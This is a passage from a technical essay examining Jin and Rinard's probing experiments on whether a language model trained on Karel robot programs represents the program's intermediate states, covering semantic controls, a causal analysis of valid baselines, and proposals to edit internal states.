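| 8 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 80.2 |

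The main evidence against pure retrieval is that the larger probes do well at depths 1 to 5, where the corpus contains no matching final grids. Guessing does not explain this result either. If a fifth of instructions are moves and obstacles block a quarter of those moves, always guessing that the robot is still on its starting square is right about 85% of the time after one instruction and 44% after five. The largest probe beats that guess by 8 points at depth 1 and by about 30 at depth 5. The linear probe does no better than the guess at the first two depths.

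Jin and Rinard also take the steady fall in the offset's accuracy with depth as evidence that states are worked out rather than recalled. If a system works out the robot's position one instruction at a time, a mistake at the second instruction carries over to every later one, so deeper states are harder to get right. A system that looked up remembered answers would not be expected to do worse at depth 5 than at depth 2, and should improve at depth 6, where remembered answers become available.

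### What the falling accuracy can show

Some of the fall comes from the task itself. The robot has rarely moved after one instruction, so its offset is easy to guess. The number of squares it might occupy then grows with every move, so any imperfect method of finding the robot's position would be less accurate at depth 5 than at depth 1.

The curve also does not quite fit accumulating errors. If every instruction carried the same risk of a mistake, the probe would lose a constant share of its remaining accuracy at each step. Instead, the largest probe loses 8% of its offset accuracy between depths 1 and 2, less than 2% between depths 5 and 6, and about 7% and 8% over the next two steps. The programs that reach depths 7 and 8 probably differ from the rest, since the model tends to write short programs and may need long ones mostly for difficult specifications.

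The results for the robot's facing don't fit a system that updates the facing at each turn, because such a system should accumulate errors there as well. With two hidden layers, accuracy stays between 86.8% and 89.1% from depth 1 to depth 6. A system that started afresh at each step, subtracting the left turns from the right ones, would do about equally well at every depth, as long as it counted accurately.

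Even if errors accumulated with program length exactly as expected, they could come from either the language model or the probe, because a probe that ran the instructions from a syntactic record would also make more mistakes on longer programs. The results by depth are therefore evidence against recall, but much weaker evidence that the language model executes the programs.

### The peak at the sixth instruction

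The linear probe's accuracy on the facing rises from 46.7% to 51.5% over the first five depths, then jumps to 59.9% at the sixth, its highest value. The probe with one hidden layer also peaks there, at 82.1%. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign of some recall. The facing depends only on the starting direction and the instructions, so the answer probably appeared in the training data. The offset also depends on the obstacles, which change from grid to grid, and accuracy on it shows almost no such peak.

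They also observe that the peak shrinks as the probes get deeper and nearly disappears with two hidden layers. Their explanation is that the model stores recalled states in a form that is easy to read, while a deeper probe can extract the states the model has inferred and so relies less on the recalled ones.

The peak could also come from the specification. Every training program has at least six instructions, so the model has probably learned not to stop earlier, and many of its programs are likely to end after exactly six. The state at depth 6 would then often be the final state, which the output grid shows. If the model copies that state from the grid, the probe could be more accurate at depth 6. This would produce the same peak without any recall from training.

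The linear probe's fall back to 51.7% at depth 8 fits recall better than copying. The corpus contains less than a quarter of the eight-instruction programs, so recall would help much less there. Copying should still help, because many of the states at that depth are probably final too. But if the model's longest programs are more often wrong, their final states don't match the output grid and copying would also fail, so the data are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

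Jin and Rinard offer two more arguments against retrieval as the whole explanation. The first compares the scores under the original rules with those under flip at each depth. The gap is close to zero at depth 1, grows up to depth 5 and then shrinks. Recalled states follow the original rules, so if the probe relied on them, the gap should widen from depth 6 onwards. This is a good argument. It also weakens the suspicion that the flip gap comes only from copying output grids, because copying should help the original probe most at the end of a program.

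The second argument is less convincing. Probes score lower when the model has to follow the reference programs, even though these match the training distribution more closely, which should make recall easier. But the model's own programs are shorter, and recall might work better on them because the corpus covers short programs far more thoroughly.

### Methods between recall and step-by-step execution

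Besides remembering a state or executing the instructions in order, a model could work out the state by combining the effects of several instructions, a method researchers have studied in other Transformers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) considered machines with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. They proved that a Transformer can reproduce such a machine's entire sequence of states with far fewer layers than there are steps. The network combines the effects of neighbouring inputs, then combines those results, and so on. Ten instructions would need about four rounds of combining.

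Some machines allow even shallower solutions. To simulate a counter that returns to zero after a fixed number, a network can add up all the inputs at once and take the remainder. It could find the robot's facing from its turns in this way. For a robot that moves left or right along a line with a wall at each end, two layers are enough, because the network can find the last time the robot reached a wall. This two-layer result does not apply directly to Karel, whose grid has two dimensions, obstacles in the interior and a new layout for each sample.

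Liu and colleagues also trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, with sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million sequences in training, far too few for memorisation to explain this accuracy. So a network can work out answers it hasn't seen without executing the steps in order. The shortcuts were less reliable outside the training conditions, and accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences and on inputs with unfamiliar counts.

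In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside language models they had trained to follow a series of rearrangements of three or five objects, and found two mechanisms. In one, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements in groups of increasing size. In the other, it first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then uses a similar grouping for the rest. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Accuracy was near perfect up to roughly the training length and then dropped steeply, unlike the gradual decline in Karel.

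A gradual decline in accuracy is poor evidence of which method the model uses, because a task can get harder with length under either one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested commercial models from three leading companies on long sequences of updates. The models did well when each update replaced a value with a new one, but their accuracy fell a lot as the sequences got longer when each update depended on the old value, as in a counter. The robot's facing is also a counter.

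Probing each layer separately would give better evidence. Li and colleagues point out that if a model advances one step per layer, the number of states a probe can read should grow steadily with depth. If it combines groups, the number should double at each layer. The Karel experiment averaged activations across all 20 layers, so it cannot distinguish these patterns. A 20-layer model also has enough layers to run ten instructions one by one, so its size doesn't rule out either method.

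Jin and Rinard's main claim could still be true if the model used a grouping method. A trace consists of intermediate states, and a model could find each state by a shortcut and still represent it. But a grouping method would weaken the case that the falling offset scores are a sign of execution.

### Hiding the output grids

The specification shows each program's destination, so Jin and Rinard ran a further experiment without this information. They replaced all five output grids with empty ones and fed the model the reference program one instruction at a time instead of having it generate its own. The model then had only the input grids and the instructions, which are enough to determine every state up to that point.

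The model had never seen a text with an empty output grid, because every output grid in training contains the robot. The authors emphasise that its activations are not guaranteed to be coherent here, so they count any remaining ability to follow the program as emergent behaviour. The table gives semantic content at the end of training, with the score from the main experiment in brackets.

| State | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
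|---|---|---|---|
| Two back | 57.7 (64.2) | 77.3 (82.8) | 81.6 (85.4) |
| One back | 60.5 (64.4) | 79.8 (83.6) | 82.5 (85.6) |
| Current | 54.6 (63.2) | 62.3 (79.1) | 63.8 (82.3) |
| One ahead | 52.4 (61.1) | 55.3 (75.1) | 56.7 (79.2) |
| Two ahead | 51.7 (60.1) | 52.9 (72.5) | 53.9 (77.3) |

The past states lose only 3 to 7 points, so most of the information about them cannot come from the output grids. A model that worked backwards from the destination to find the robot's earlier positions would have done much worse. The activations must carry information forward from the input grids and the instructions, either as a record or as a set of states.

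The scores for the current state are low because the next instruction is now random and the model has not read it. Guessing that nothing changes, with perfect knowledge of the previous state, would score about 75 under the same assumptions about moves and obstacles as before. Multiplying this by the largest probe's score of 82.5 on the previous state gives about 62, close to its 63.8 on the current one. The probe seems to recover the robot's previous state and estimate the current one from it. For future states, all three probes fall to between about 52 and 57, and extra hidden layers hardly help, since no probe can extract information that the activations lack.

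The comparison with the main experiment is confounded because both the grids and the programs changed. The random programs and the strangeness of the text could each account for part of the loss in every row.

### What the controls show when the outputs are hidden

The flip rules are a better control here than in the main experiment because the output grids can no longer favour the original rules. The gaps between the original and flipped rules are tiny, ranging from about zero to 0.7 points across three probes and five states. With a linear probe, all five gaps are positive and grow significantly with generative accuracy during the second half of training, but none of the ten trends for the larger probes is significant.

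Jin and Rinard reply that flip is a very strong baseline, because a probe can often get the flipped state by reflecting the original one. This is a fair defence of the larger probes, but it means those probes' results cannot distinguish stored states from a stored record. The linear probe is more informative because it cannot easily do the reflection. The paper breaks its gaps down by depth for the state one step back.

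| Depth | Flip: facing | Flip: all three features | Adversarial: facing | Adversarial: all three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

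The facing accounts for most of the flip gap, and its gap is positive at every depth except the first. If the activations stored the starting direction and the turns separately, a linear probe should find the original and flipped facings equally hard. For the probe to do better on the original, the model must already have combined the two in the correct sense, at least partly. The gap of 3.1 points at depth 5 is roughly three standard errors if each test program counts as one observation, though it is also the largest of nine gaps. The effect is small, but it is the cleanest evidence in the experiment that the model does some of the interpreting.

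The adversarial gaps are much larger, from about 4 to 15 points, and all 15 gaps grow significantly with generative accuracy. As in the main experiment, they are harder to interpret because the adversarial rules turn the robot more often. After two random instructions, the best guess from the starting direction alone correctly predicts which way the robot faces 44% of the time under the original rules and 36% under the adversarial ones. This difference accounts for 8 of the 25 points in the table, and the extra turns that a probe has to follow could account for more.

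Comparing probes of different sizes supports this caution. For the state one step back, the adversarial gap is 15.1 points for a probe with one hidden layer and 4.8 for a probe with two. The larger probe scores 77.7 on the adversarial states, so here too the activations must contain a usable record of the instructions. Much of the smaller probe's gap therefore comes from its limited ability to execute the harder rules.

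Neither control supports recall as the source of the gaps. The corpus has no final grids to recall before depth 6, so recall could favour the original rules only from that depth onwards, but the adversarial gap is widest at depth 2 and the flip gap at depth 5. The gaps may shrink later partly because the linear probe has difficulty with long programs, which would bring its scores under all the rules closer together. That does not explain how recall could produce the gaps at earlier depths.

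## A causal model of the experiment and a repaired control

Jin and Rinard attributed the drop under changed meanings to the language model, but harder rules or the visible output grids could also have caused it. Their follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, uses structural causal models, a formal way of writing down what influences what, to work out when researchers can attribute such a drop to the model. It then repeats the experiment with a control designed to meet those conditions.

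### Mediators and moderators

A structural causal model is a diagram in which each quantity is a node and each arrow marks a possible influence. Leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that one quantity does not directly influence another. In Jin and Rinard's example, an employee may or may not bring an umbrella to work. The weather influences the forecast, and the weather, the forecast and a late start to the morning all influence whether the employee brings the umbrella. The weather and the late start are exogenous variables because no arrows point to them.

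The weather affects whether the employee takes an umbrella in two ways, since the employee may look out of the window or act on the forecast. The forecast is a mediator because it carries part of the weather's effect. The late start is a moderator because it carries none of that effect but can weaken the forecast's influence, since someone in a hurry may not check it.

To find out how much of the effect passes through the forecast, imagine forcing the weather station to predict sun whatever the weather. This intervention, written do(forecast = sun), removes the arrow from the weather to the forecast and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. The difference it makes on a rainy day is the necessary indirect effect:

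E[umbrella | rain] − E[umbrella | rain, do(forecast = sun)]

E is the average, here the share of employees who bring an umbrella. If 80% bring one on rainy days and 50% would bring one after a false forecast of sun, the forecast accounts for 30 percentage points.

### The corpus as a causal model

In the model of the Karel corpus, the exogenous variables are the starting grid s₀ and the instructions a₁ to aₙ. Each instruction and the state before it cause the next state, so the diagram is a chain from s₀ to sₙ with one instruction entering at each step. The training text contains s₀, sₙ and the instructions. The states s₁ to sₙ₋₁ are latent variables, which help produce the text but never appear in it. The diagram shows one chain, but a real specification has five, all with the same instructions.

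Jin and Rinard then extend the diagram to cover the whole probing experiment. The rules of the robot language influence a probe's score by three routes:

- They determine the final grids in the training text, from which the language model learns.
- They determine the labels on which the researchers train the probe.
- They determine the correct answers against which the researchers score the probe.

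The question concerns only the route through the language model, so the language model corresponds to the forecast. The matching intervention is to train it on text produced under different rules while the probe's labels still follow the original ones. Any loss of accuracy would be the effect that passes through the language model. Jin and Rinard call this retraining prohibitively expensive for large models, but the model in this experiment was small enough that they could have retrained it.

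Latent causal probing is easily confused, because of its name, with causal probing, in which researchers edit a property inside a model's activations and observe how the output changes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges such edits by their completeness (how thoroughly they change the targeted property) and their selectivity (how little they disturb other properties). Latent causal probing instead considers how a change in the training data affects the activations, so it can show where the information in them came from but not whether the model uses it.

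### What was wrong with the first control

The diagram shows why the visible output grids spoil the first control. The language model wrote the probed programs with those grids in its context, so the text at probing time contained information about the original rules, regardless of what the model had learned in training. All three routes therefore affect the activations, and comparing the two probes no longer isolates the route through training.

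Jin and Rinard also concede that the adversarial semantics, which reinterpret the two marker instructions as turns, may be harder. The drop "could be attributable to increased task difficulty", for both the language model and the probe. The flip semantics avoid this second flaw but not the first.

### When a drop in accuracy counts

To state the repair, write acc(X, Y) for the probe's expected accuracy when X is the set of rules behind the language model's training text and Y is the set behind the probe's labels. Let T be the true rules and B some baseline rules. There are four possible scores:

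| | Probe labels follow T | Probe labels follow B |
|---|---|---|
| **Training text follows T** | acc(T, T) | acc(T, B) |
| **Training text follows B** | acc(B, T) | acc(B, B) |

The researchers have a language model trained on the true rules, so they can measure the top row by training two probes. The bottom row would take a second language model. The effect carried by the language model compares the two rows, acc(T, T) − acc(B, T). The mediated measurement compares the two columns, acc(T, T) − acc(T, B). Jin and Rinard call B a valid baseline if it meets two conditions, which I will call matched and crossed:

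- Matched: acc(B, B) ≥ acc(T, T). When the text and the labels follow the same rules, the baseline is at least as easy as the true rules.
- Crossed: acc(T, B) ≥ acc(B, T). When they follow different rules, reading baseline states from a model trained on true text is at least as easy as the reverse.

The proof that a positive mediated measurement implies a positive effect is short.

1. Assume that acc(T, T) − acc(T, B) > 0.
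2. By the crossed condition, acc(B, T) is no larger than acc(T, B). Subtracting the smaller number leaves at least as much, so acc(T, T) − acc(B, T) ≥ acc(T, T) − acc(T, B).
3. The left side is the effect carried by the language model, and the right side is positive by assumption. The effect is therefore positive.

The matched condition gives the same result with the roles exchanged. Since acc(B, B) is at least acc(T, T), the difference acc(B, B) − acc(T, B) is also at least as large as the mediated measurement. That difference is the accuracy a probe for the baseline rules would lose if its language model had learned from true text instead.

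The published proof also includes the false claim that the effect for the true rules never exceeds the effect with the roles exchanged. The error comes from writing acc(B, T) where the proof's own definition has acc(T, B). Scores of 50 for both matched cases, 40 for acc(T, B) and 30 for acc(B, T) satisfy both conditions, but the effect is 20 for the true rules and 10 with the roles exchanged. The main result still holds, because each effect is positive by its own condition. The conclusion about the real language model needs only the crossed condition.

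An invalid baseline can produce a measured drop when the effect is zero. Suppose the language model stores only a record of the instructions, whichever rules it learns from, and a probe can execute the true rules 80% of the time but the harder baseline rules only 70% of the time. Then acc(T, T) and acc(B, T) are both 80%, while acc(T, B) and acc(B, B) are both 70%. The measured drop is 10 points even though the effect is zero. Both conditions fail, as they should. The adversarial semantics might be a case like this.

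### Bound and free states

The follow-up also formalises the point that some hidden states are easier to learn about than others. Suppose a corpus consists of one program, in which turnRight follows putMarker. Under the usual rules, the robot adds a marker and then turns right. Jin and Rinard offer an alternative where putMarker sends the robot to a random location, and turnRight brings it back, adds the marker and turns it right. Both sets of rules produce the same text, but they differ on where the robot is between the two instructions.

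A state is free if two causal models that both generate the training data give it different values. Otherwise the training data determine its value, and it is bound. Training programs have 6 to 10 instructions, so Jin and Rinard count the states after instructions 6 to 10 as bound, and those after instructions 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 as free.

This classification assumes that the corpus contains every combination of starting grid and program, which is impossible. Even the 1 million samples reported in the follow-up would include at most 8% of the possible programs, each with only a handful of grids. "Bound" therefore means that the state lies at a depth where the corpus includes some final grids.

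Whether a state is free also depends on which rival rules are allowed. Jin and Rinard allow every causal model over the same variables, including models in which turnRight does one thing as the third instruction and another as the seventh. If each instruction has to do the same thing at every step, a complete corpus leaves no state free. For any starting grid, the corpus would include the six-instruction program that alternates turnLeft and turnRight three times and ends where it began. It would also include the seven-instruction program that adds a move at the end. Both programs have the same sixth state, so the final grid of the longer one shows what a single move does to that state. The same method works for every instruction on every grid, and the first five states of any program can be derived from the results.

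A good score on free states is therefore evidence that the model's representations extend one set of rules to depths where the text never showed the result. This can reasonably be called induction, though it requires the assumption that instructions behave consistently.

The distinction yields four measurements, depending on which states the researchers use to train the probe and which they use to test it.

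| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Name |
|---|---|---|
| bound states | bound states | deductive knowledge |
| bound states | free states | inductive bias |
| free states | bound states | deductive bias |
| free states | free states | inductive knowledge |

The two measurements of knowledge show how much a probe can extract when it is trained and tested on the same kind of state, while the two measurements of bias show whether a way of reading the activations that works for one kind also works for the other. If the model stored early and later states in different formats, a probe might do well on both measurements of knowledge and badly on both measurements of bias.

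### The repaired experiment

The new experiment uses random programs of 1 to 15 instructions instead of programs the model wrote. Jin and Rinard also replace the final grid in the specification with a copy of the starting grid. The starting grid does not depend on the robot's rules, so the text no longer helps one set of rules more than another.

Copied grids depart less from the training data than the empty grids of the earlier experiment with hidden outputs, because they still have a robot in them. The visible grids also don't change in roughly one training sample in twenty, so the model has been trained on similar specifications. But every training program was correct for its specification, and most random programs are incorrect for these because they don't return the robot to its starting state. Some are also longer than any program in the corpus. Both differences probably lower the probe's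 raw accuracy, and neither depends on which rules the probe's labels follow.

The baseline in the main results is the rotated semantics, in which turnRight acts as turnLeft, turnLeft as move, and move as turnRight, while the marker instructions keep their meanings. The language still has two turns, one move and two instructions that don't affect the probed features. The table traces the example program turnRight, move, turnLeft, move from (0,0), facing east, on an open grid. The last column shows an additional baseline that swaps only move and turnLeft.

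| After | Original | Rotated | move and turnLeft swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0,0), east | (0,0), east | (0,0), east |
| turnRight | (0,0), south | (0,0), north | (0,0), south |
| move | (0,−1), south | (0,0), east | (0,0), east |
| turnLeft | (0,−1), east | (1,0), east | (1,0), east |
| move | (1,−1), east | (1,0), south | (1,0), north |

Under the rotation, the robot ends at (1,0), facing south. A probe with access only to the original trace would have trouble producing the new one, because the robot moves at different times in the two traces. The probe would need to recover the instructions and run them under the new rules.

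### Raw and mediated results

By the end of training, the mediated measurement was positive in all four settings for all three probe sizes. The linear probe had the lowest raw and mediated results in every setting. The probe with two hidden layers had the highest raw accuracy in every setting, but the highest mediated measurement in only two. On deductive bias, the probe with one hidden layer did substantially better.

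The table gives approximate percentages for the two measurements of knowledge. Subtracting the mediated measurement from the raw accuracy gives the accuracy on the rotated rules.

| | Raw accuracy | Rotated rules | Mediated measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound states, one hidden layer | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Bound states, two hidden layers | 51 | 36 | 15 |
| Free states, one hidden layer | 52 | 48 | 4 |
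| Free states, two hidden layers | 58 | 51 | 7 |

Probes read free states more accurately than bound ones, yet the language model accounts for less of the result for free states. Jin and Rinard conclude that raw accuracy can mislead, but they do not explain why the order reverses.

Part of the explanation is that most free states occur after only a few instructions, when the robot is still easy to locate. If all program lengths from 1 to 15 are equally common, the first five states make up about 81% of the free ones. The best guess from the starting direction alone would get the robot's facing right about 38% of the time on free states and 26% on bound ones. This guess works equally well for the rotated rules, which have the same number of turns, so it raises both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

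That accounts for the higher raw accuracy on free states but not for the smaller gap. The gap is smaller on free states because the probes for the original rules lose only 4 and 7 points between free and bound states, while the probes for the rotated rules lose 12 and 15. We would expect this if the activations contain both a record of the instructions and, in some form, the robot's true states. A probe for the rotated rules has to execute the recorded instructions itself. After one or two instructions this takes little work, so the probe is nearly as accurate as one that can read the true state directly. After six to ten instructions it takes a lot of work, and being able to read the true state directly is a much bigger advantage.

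Recall could produce the same pattern, since remembered results follow the true rules and would help the original probe only at the depths of the bound states. The mediated measurement would correctly include that help in the language model's effect, because the model learned those results in training. But the help would not be evidence that the model computes states. Accuracy and gaps at each depth from 1 to 15 would help to separate recall from computation, since recall should begin abruptly at the sixth instruction.

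The smaller numbers, 4 and 7 points on free states, are therefore more interesting, because recall of final grids can hardly explain them. They are modest and come from a single trained language model, but they are positive in a setting where neither the output grid nor the difficulty of the rules easily explains them.

With the first paper's probe settings, both measurements of knowledge were slightly lower, and all four mediated measurements stayed above zero. Jin and Rinard suggest that those settings bring the probe closer to the best possible solution. A probe that executes instructions better should indeed depend less on any states the model has already computed. These settings correspond to the late start in the umbrella example.

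### Swapping two instructions at a time

Jin and Rinard repeated the analysis with two simpler baselines. Swapping move and turnLeft gave mediated measurements nearly identical to those of the rotation, although the swap changes only two instructions. Swapping turnLeft and turnRight, the flip semantics of the first paper, gave noise centred on zero.

They again explain the null result by saying that a probe can usually get the flipped states by reflecting the true ones. No such reflection exists for the swap of move and turnLeft, because it changes when the robot moves as well as which way.

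The null result also casts doubt on the first paper's flip control. The original rules had an advantage in that control, but it disappears with random programs and a copied grid. This agrees with the near-zero gaps in the earlier experiment with hidden outputs, and it suggests that much of the original flip gap came from the output grids or the model's choice of programs. The adversarial control has its own flaw, so the case that the language model supplies part of the semantics now depends mainly on the follow-up.

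### Are the baselines valid?

Jin and Rinard justify both conditions in one sentence, saying that the true and baseline rules are "clearly symmetric from a language modeling perspective", a claim worth checking.

If we rename every instruction in a corpus produced under the baseline rules after what it does there, a turnRight that turns the robot left becomes a turnLeft. Random sampling makes every program of a given length equally likely, so the renamed corpus has the same distribution as one produced under the original rules. The names mean nothing to a network that starts from random weights. On average over training runs, a network trained on baseline text is therefore the ordinary network with its vocabulary relabelled, and acc(B, B) equals acc(T, T). The matched condition holds for any permutation of the instructions, but not automatically for the adversarial semantics, which give two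 instructions the same meaning and so cannot be undone by renaming.

Applying the same renaming to acc(B, T) turns the network into the ordinary one and makes the probe's labels, which followed the true rules, follow the inverse of the reassignment. The crossed condition thus compares the probe's accuracy under a reassignment with its accuracy under the inverse. A swap is its own inverse, so the two accuracies are equal and the condition holds exactly. The inverse of a three-way rotation is a different reassignment, in which turnRight acts as move, turnLeft as turnRight and move as turnLeft. Symmetry between language models alone does not rule out higher probe accuracy under those rules than under the original rotation.

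Another symmetry comes close to closing this gap. Reflecting every grid and exchanging the two turns changes a robot that follows the rotation into one that follows the inverse rotation. The two baselines are therefore equally hard if random grids are as likely as their mirror images and the network learns equally well from grids whose rows run the other way. Both assumptions are plausible, though the second is not exact for a Transformer. Training one more set of probes on the inverse rotation would test this with little extra computation. At least one of the two rotations must meet the crossed condition, so if both gave a positive mediated measurement, there would be no need to know which one meets it.

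The swap of move and turnLeft needs none of these extra assumptions, and its results almost match those of the rotation. It should be the main evidence for the argument, even though the paper presents it as a check on the main experiment.

### Whether one positive baseline is enough

According to Jin and Rinard, one positive result from a valid baseline is enough to accept the hypothesis, and a negative result from another is no reason to reject it. The proof supports this rule even if researchers try several baselines before one gives a positive result, because the mediated measurement is a lower bound on the effect for that baseline. A lower bound of 12 points rules out zero effect, but a lower bound of zero is compatible with an effect of any size.

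The flip is a swap, so acc(T, B) equals acc(B, T) on average, and the mediated measurement estimates the effect itself rather than a lower limit on it. The null result means that a language model trained under flipped rules would give a probe about the same access to the true states as the real one. This is still not evidence against state tracking, because such a model could track the mirror-image robot while the probe computes the reflection.

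Selective reporting is a more practical worry, since three baselines, three probes and four settings give 36 chances for a small positive number to turn up by accident. But there was little room to pick a favourable baseline among rearrangements of the two turns and the move. Only five exist, and the three baselines in the paper cover every distinct case, because reflection pairs the rotation with its inverse, and the swap of move and turnLeft with the swap of move and turnRight. Swaps with a marker instruction, such as move with putMarker, would be equally valid and a good further test.

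A positive measurement doesn't establish which part of the rules the model has learned. Suppose its activations distinguished turns from moves but recorded the direction of each turn only through the instruction's name. Swapping move with turnLeft would hurt the probe, and swapping the two turns would not, which is the observed pattern. A model that tracks the robot completely would produce the same pattern, since the probe can map its states to their mirror images. The model must somehow tell left from right to write correct programs, but these baselines cannot show that the probes are reading states in which it has already done so. The small gap that a linear probe found between the original and flipped facings, when the outputs were hidden, is better evidence on that point.

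Jin's thesis concludes more broadly from the experiments that statistical models of language are "latent concept learners", capable of inferring the hidden variables behind their training text. One clear case is enough to support a claim about what such models are capable of, as it was to refute the first paper's hypothesis.

### Baselines have to change the text

Under this analysis, random labels such as Hewitt and Liang's random tags are also a poor baseline because they leave the training text unchanged. A model trained in the world with random tags would be the same model, so acc(B, T) equals acc(T, T) and the effect is zero by construction. Such a baseline can meet the crossed condition only if the mediated measurement is zero or negative. A valid baseline must be one that would have produced different training text.

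An interpreter can produce such text for programs. For English, Jin and Rinard ask what the data would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb. Parts of speech describe text more than they cause it, so it may be impossible to define a second causal model.

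## Whether the model uses the robot's state when it writes a program

A probe can show that the robot's state is readable from the model's activations, but not that the model relies on that state to choose its next instruction. Jin and Rinard's experiments do not test whether it does, and neither the correlation with generative accuracy nor the mediated measurements can settle the question. In 2024 Rinard told MIT News that the results were consistent with the model using its internal picture of the robot's world, but that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question."

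A probe could read the robot's state from the model's activations even if that state had no influence on the output. Suppose the model works out the whole program while reading the specification, then writes it one instruction at a time. To choose the fourth instruction, it needs only the finished program and the number of instructions already written. The activations might still contain the robot's position, left over from working out the program, but changing it there would not affect what the model writes. The probes for future states did find some information about instructions not yet written, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

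### Why using the state would help

The reason Jin and Rinard gave for expecting a model to infer the states, that they help to predict the last instruction, is also a reason to expect it to use them. The benefit is easiest to calculate for the longest training programs, which have only one instruction left after the ninth. If the model knows where the five robots stand, the output grids almost fix the tenth instruction:

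- if any robot has to change square, it is move
- if the robots have to make a quarter turn, it is the matching turn
- if nothing visible has to change, it is one of the two marker instructions

A move that obstacles block in all five grids would also change nothing, but if a quarter of moves are blocked, this happens about once in a thousand cases. Knowing the states would reduce the model's perplexity on the tenth instruction from 5 to about 1.3, because the only uncertainty left would be which marker instruction to write.

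The states also help a model decide when to stop. Every program in the corpus is correct, so a program can end only when all five robots match their output grids. A model that tracks the robots can rule out the end marker whenever any of them doesn't match.

The robots' states help less earlier in a program, because many routes still lead to the destination. They still simplify the problem, because a model that represents the robots' current positions can treat writing the rest of the program as a new, shorter problem, specified by the current grids and the output grids.

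### Program writers with built-in states

Before the MIT experiments began, program synthesis researchers had tested this idea on the full Karel language by building the intermediate states into their systems. Shin, Polosukhin and Song (2018) built a system that first predicted the robot's sequence of actions from the grids, then wrote a program from that sequence. Chen, Liu and Song (2019) ran each unfinished program in an interpreter and fed the resulting grids back to the network before it wrote the next token.

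Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, replaced the interpreter with a small network. The network updates a list of numbers that stands in for the current grid, starting from the true input and changing after every token. The system chooses the next token by comparing this stand-in with the output grid. Training provides no intermediate states and only requires the stand-in to match the output once the reference program has finished.

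Chen and colleagues compared the systems on the same 2,500 test problems. A program counts as correct if it works on the five given pairs of grids and on a sixth, unseen pair.

| System | Source of intermediate states | Correct programs | Same as the reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues | none | 77.1% | 32.2% |
| Shin, Polosukhin and Song | predicted actions | 81.3% | 42.8% |
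| Chen, Song and Tian | learned stand-in for the grid | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Chen, Liu and Song | interpreter | 86.0% | 39.4% |

All three systems with states did better than the one without, by 4 to 9 points, and true states from an interpreter helped most. The systems differ in other ways too, so the states may not account for the whole gain.

The same paper gives a cleaner comparison in its experiments on short C programs that process lists, which removed one part of the system at a time. The full system solved 55.2% of the problems. A version that applied the learned execution only to the finished program solved 42.9%, and a version without learned execution solved 38.6%. Updating the state after every token therefore raised the share of problems solved by about 12 percentage points.

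These results show that a model that writes programs benefits from states when it is designed to use them to choose the next token. The Transformer in the MIT experiments is not designed this way, so it could have learned to use states but did not have to.

### Editing the state

The direct test is to change the robot's state in the model's activations and check whether the next instructions change to match. In the earlier example, the model has written turnRight, move, turnLeft and is about to write move. The robot is at (0,−1), facing east, and must end at (1,−1), also facing east. A researcher alters the activations until a probe decodes a different direction for the robot, then lets the model continue writing.

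| Facing after the edit | Shortest continuation that suits it | Where the real robot would end up |
|---|---|---|
| east (no edit) | move | (1,−1), east |
| north | turnRight, move | (0,−2), south |
| south | turnLeft, move | (0,0), north |
| west | two turns the same way, move | (−1,−1), west |

If the model ignores the state, it will write move in every row. If the edit only damages the activations, the model will write instructions that suit neither robot. If the model uses the state, it will write a program that is right for the imagined robot and wrong for the real one. This is very unlikely to happen by chance in all three edited rows.

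The simplest edit uses a linear probe, which has a list of weights for each facing. The researcher adds the weights for the new facing to the activations:

h′ = h + γ · w

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of the probe's weights for "north", and γ sets the strength of the edit. The test also needs a control in which the researcher adds a random list of the same size.

The Karel experiment would complicate the test because the edit has to target the robot's state one step back. Editing the "current" state would come close to editing the next instruction itself.

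The edit must also turn all five robots in a specification by the same amount. Every instruction turns all five alike, so if the edit turned only one, no program could leave them all facing the right way at the end.

The model also receives the earlier instructions again at every step, so it could recompute the true state after writing turnRight and undo the edit. The researcher would have to repeat the edit at each step or score only the first new instruction.

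Finally, the published probes read an average over all 20 layers, which does not tell a researcher which layer to change.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) studies models that solve Rubik's cubes. It edits the cube state represented inside a model, replacing it with one that is equally far from the solution but shares no good next move with the original, so a model unaffected by the edit cannot succeed by luck. Models explicitly trained to represent the cube responded to the edits more often than a model without that training.

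### Edits in Othello models

In the best-known test of this kind, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer on transcripts of Othello games and used probes to change the board encoded in its activations. As Jin and Rinard describe it, the moves the model then generated were consistent with the edited board. Later researchers have repeated and refined the result. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer already had an effect, but editing several worked better, probably because the network builds the board up gradually and uses it along the way. *MetaOthello* (2026) changed or erased pieces at all eight layers of models that had learned more than one version of the rules. Probes for two versions could have only moderately similar weights, yet the probe for one version could edit boards in the other about as well as that version's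 own probe. Similarity between two representations is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses them in the same way.

### Complete and selective edits

An edit can mislead in two ways. If it changes only some of the places where the network stores the robot's direction, a probe may read north while the rest of the network still uses east. The model would then write `move`, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it does not use the state. If the edit also disturbs the robot's position or the record of earlier instructions, the model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the robot's direction.

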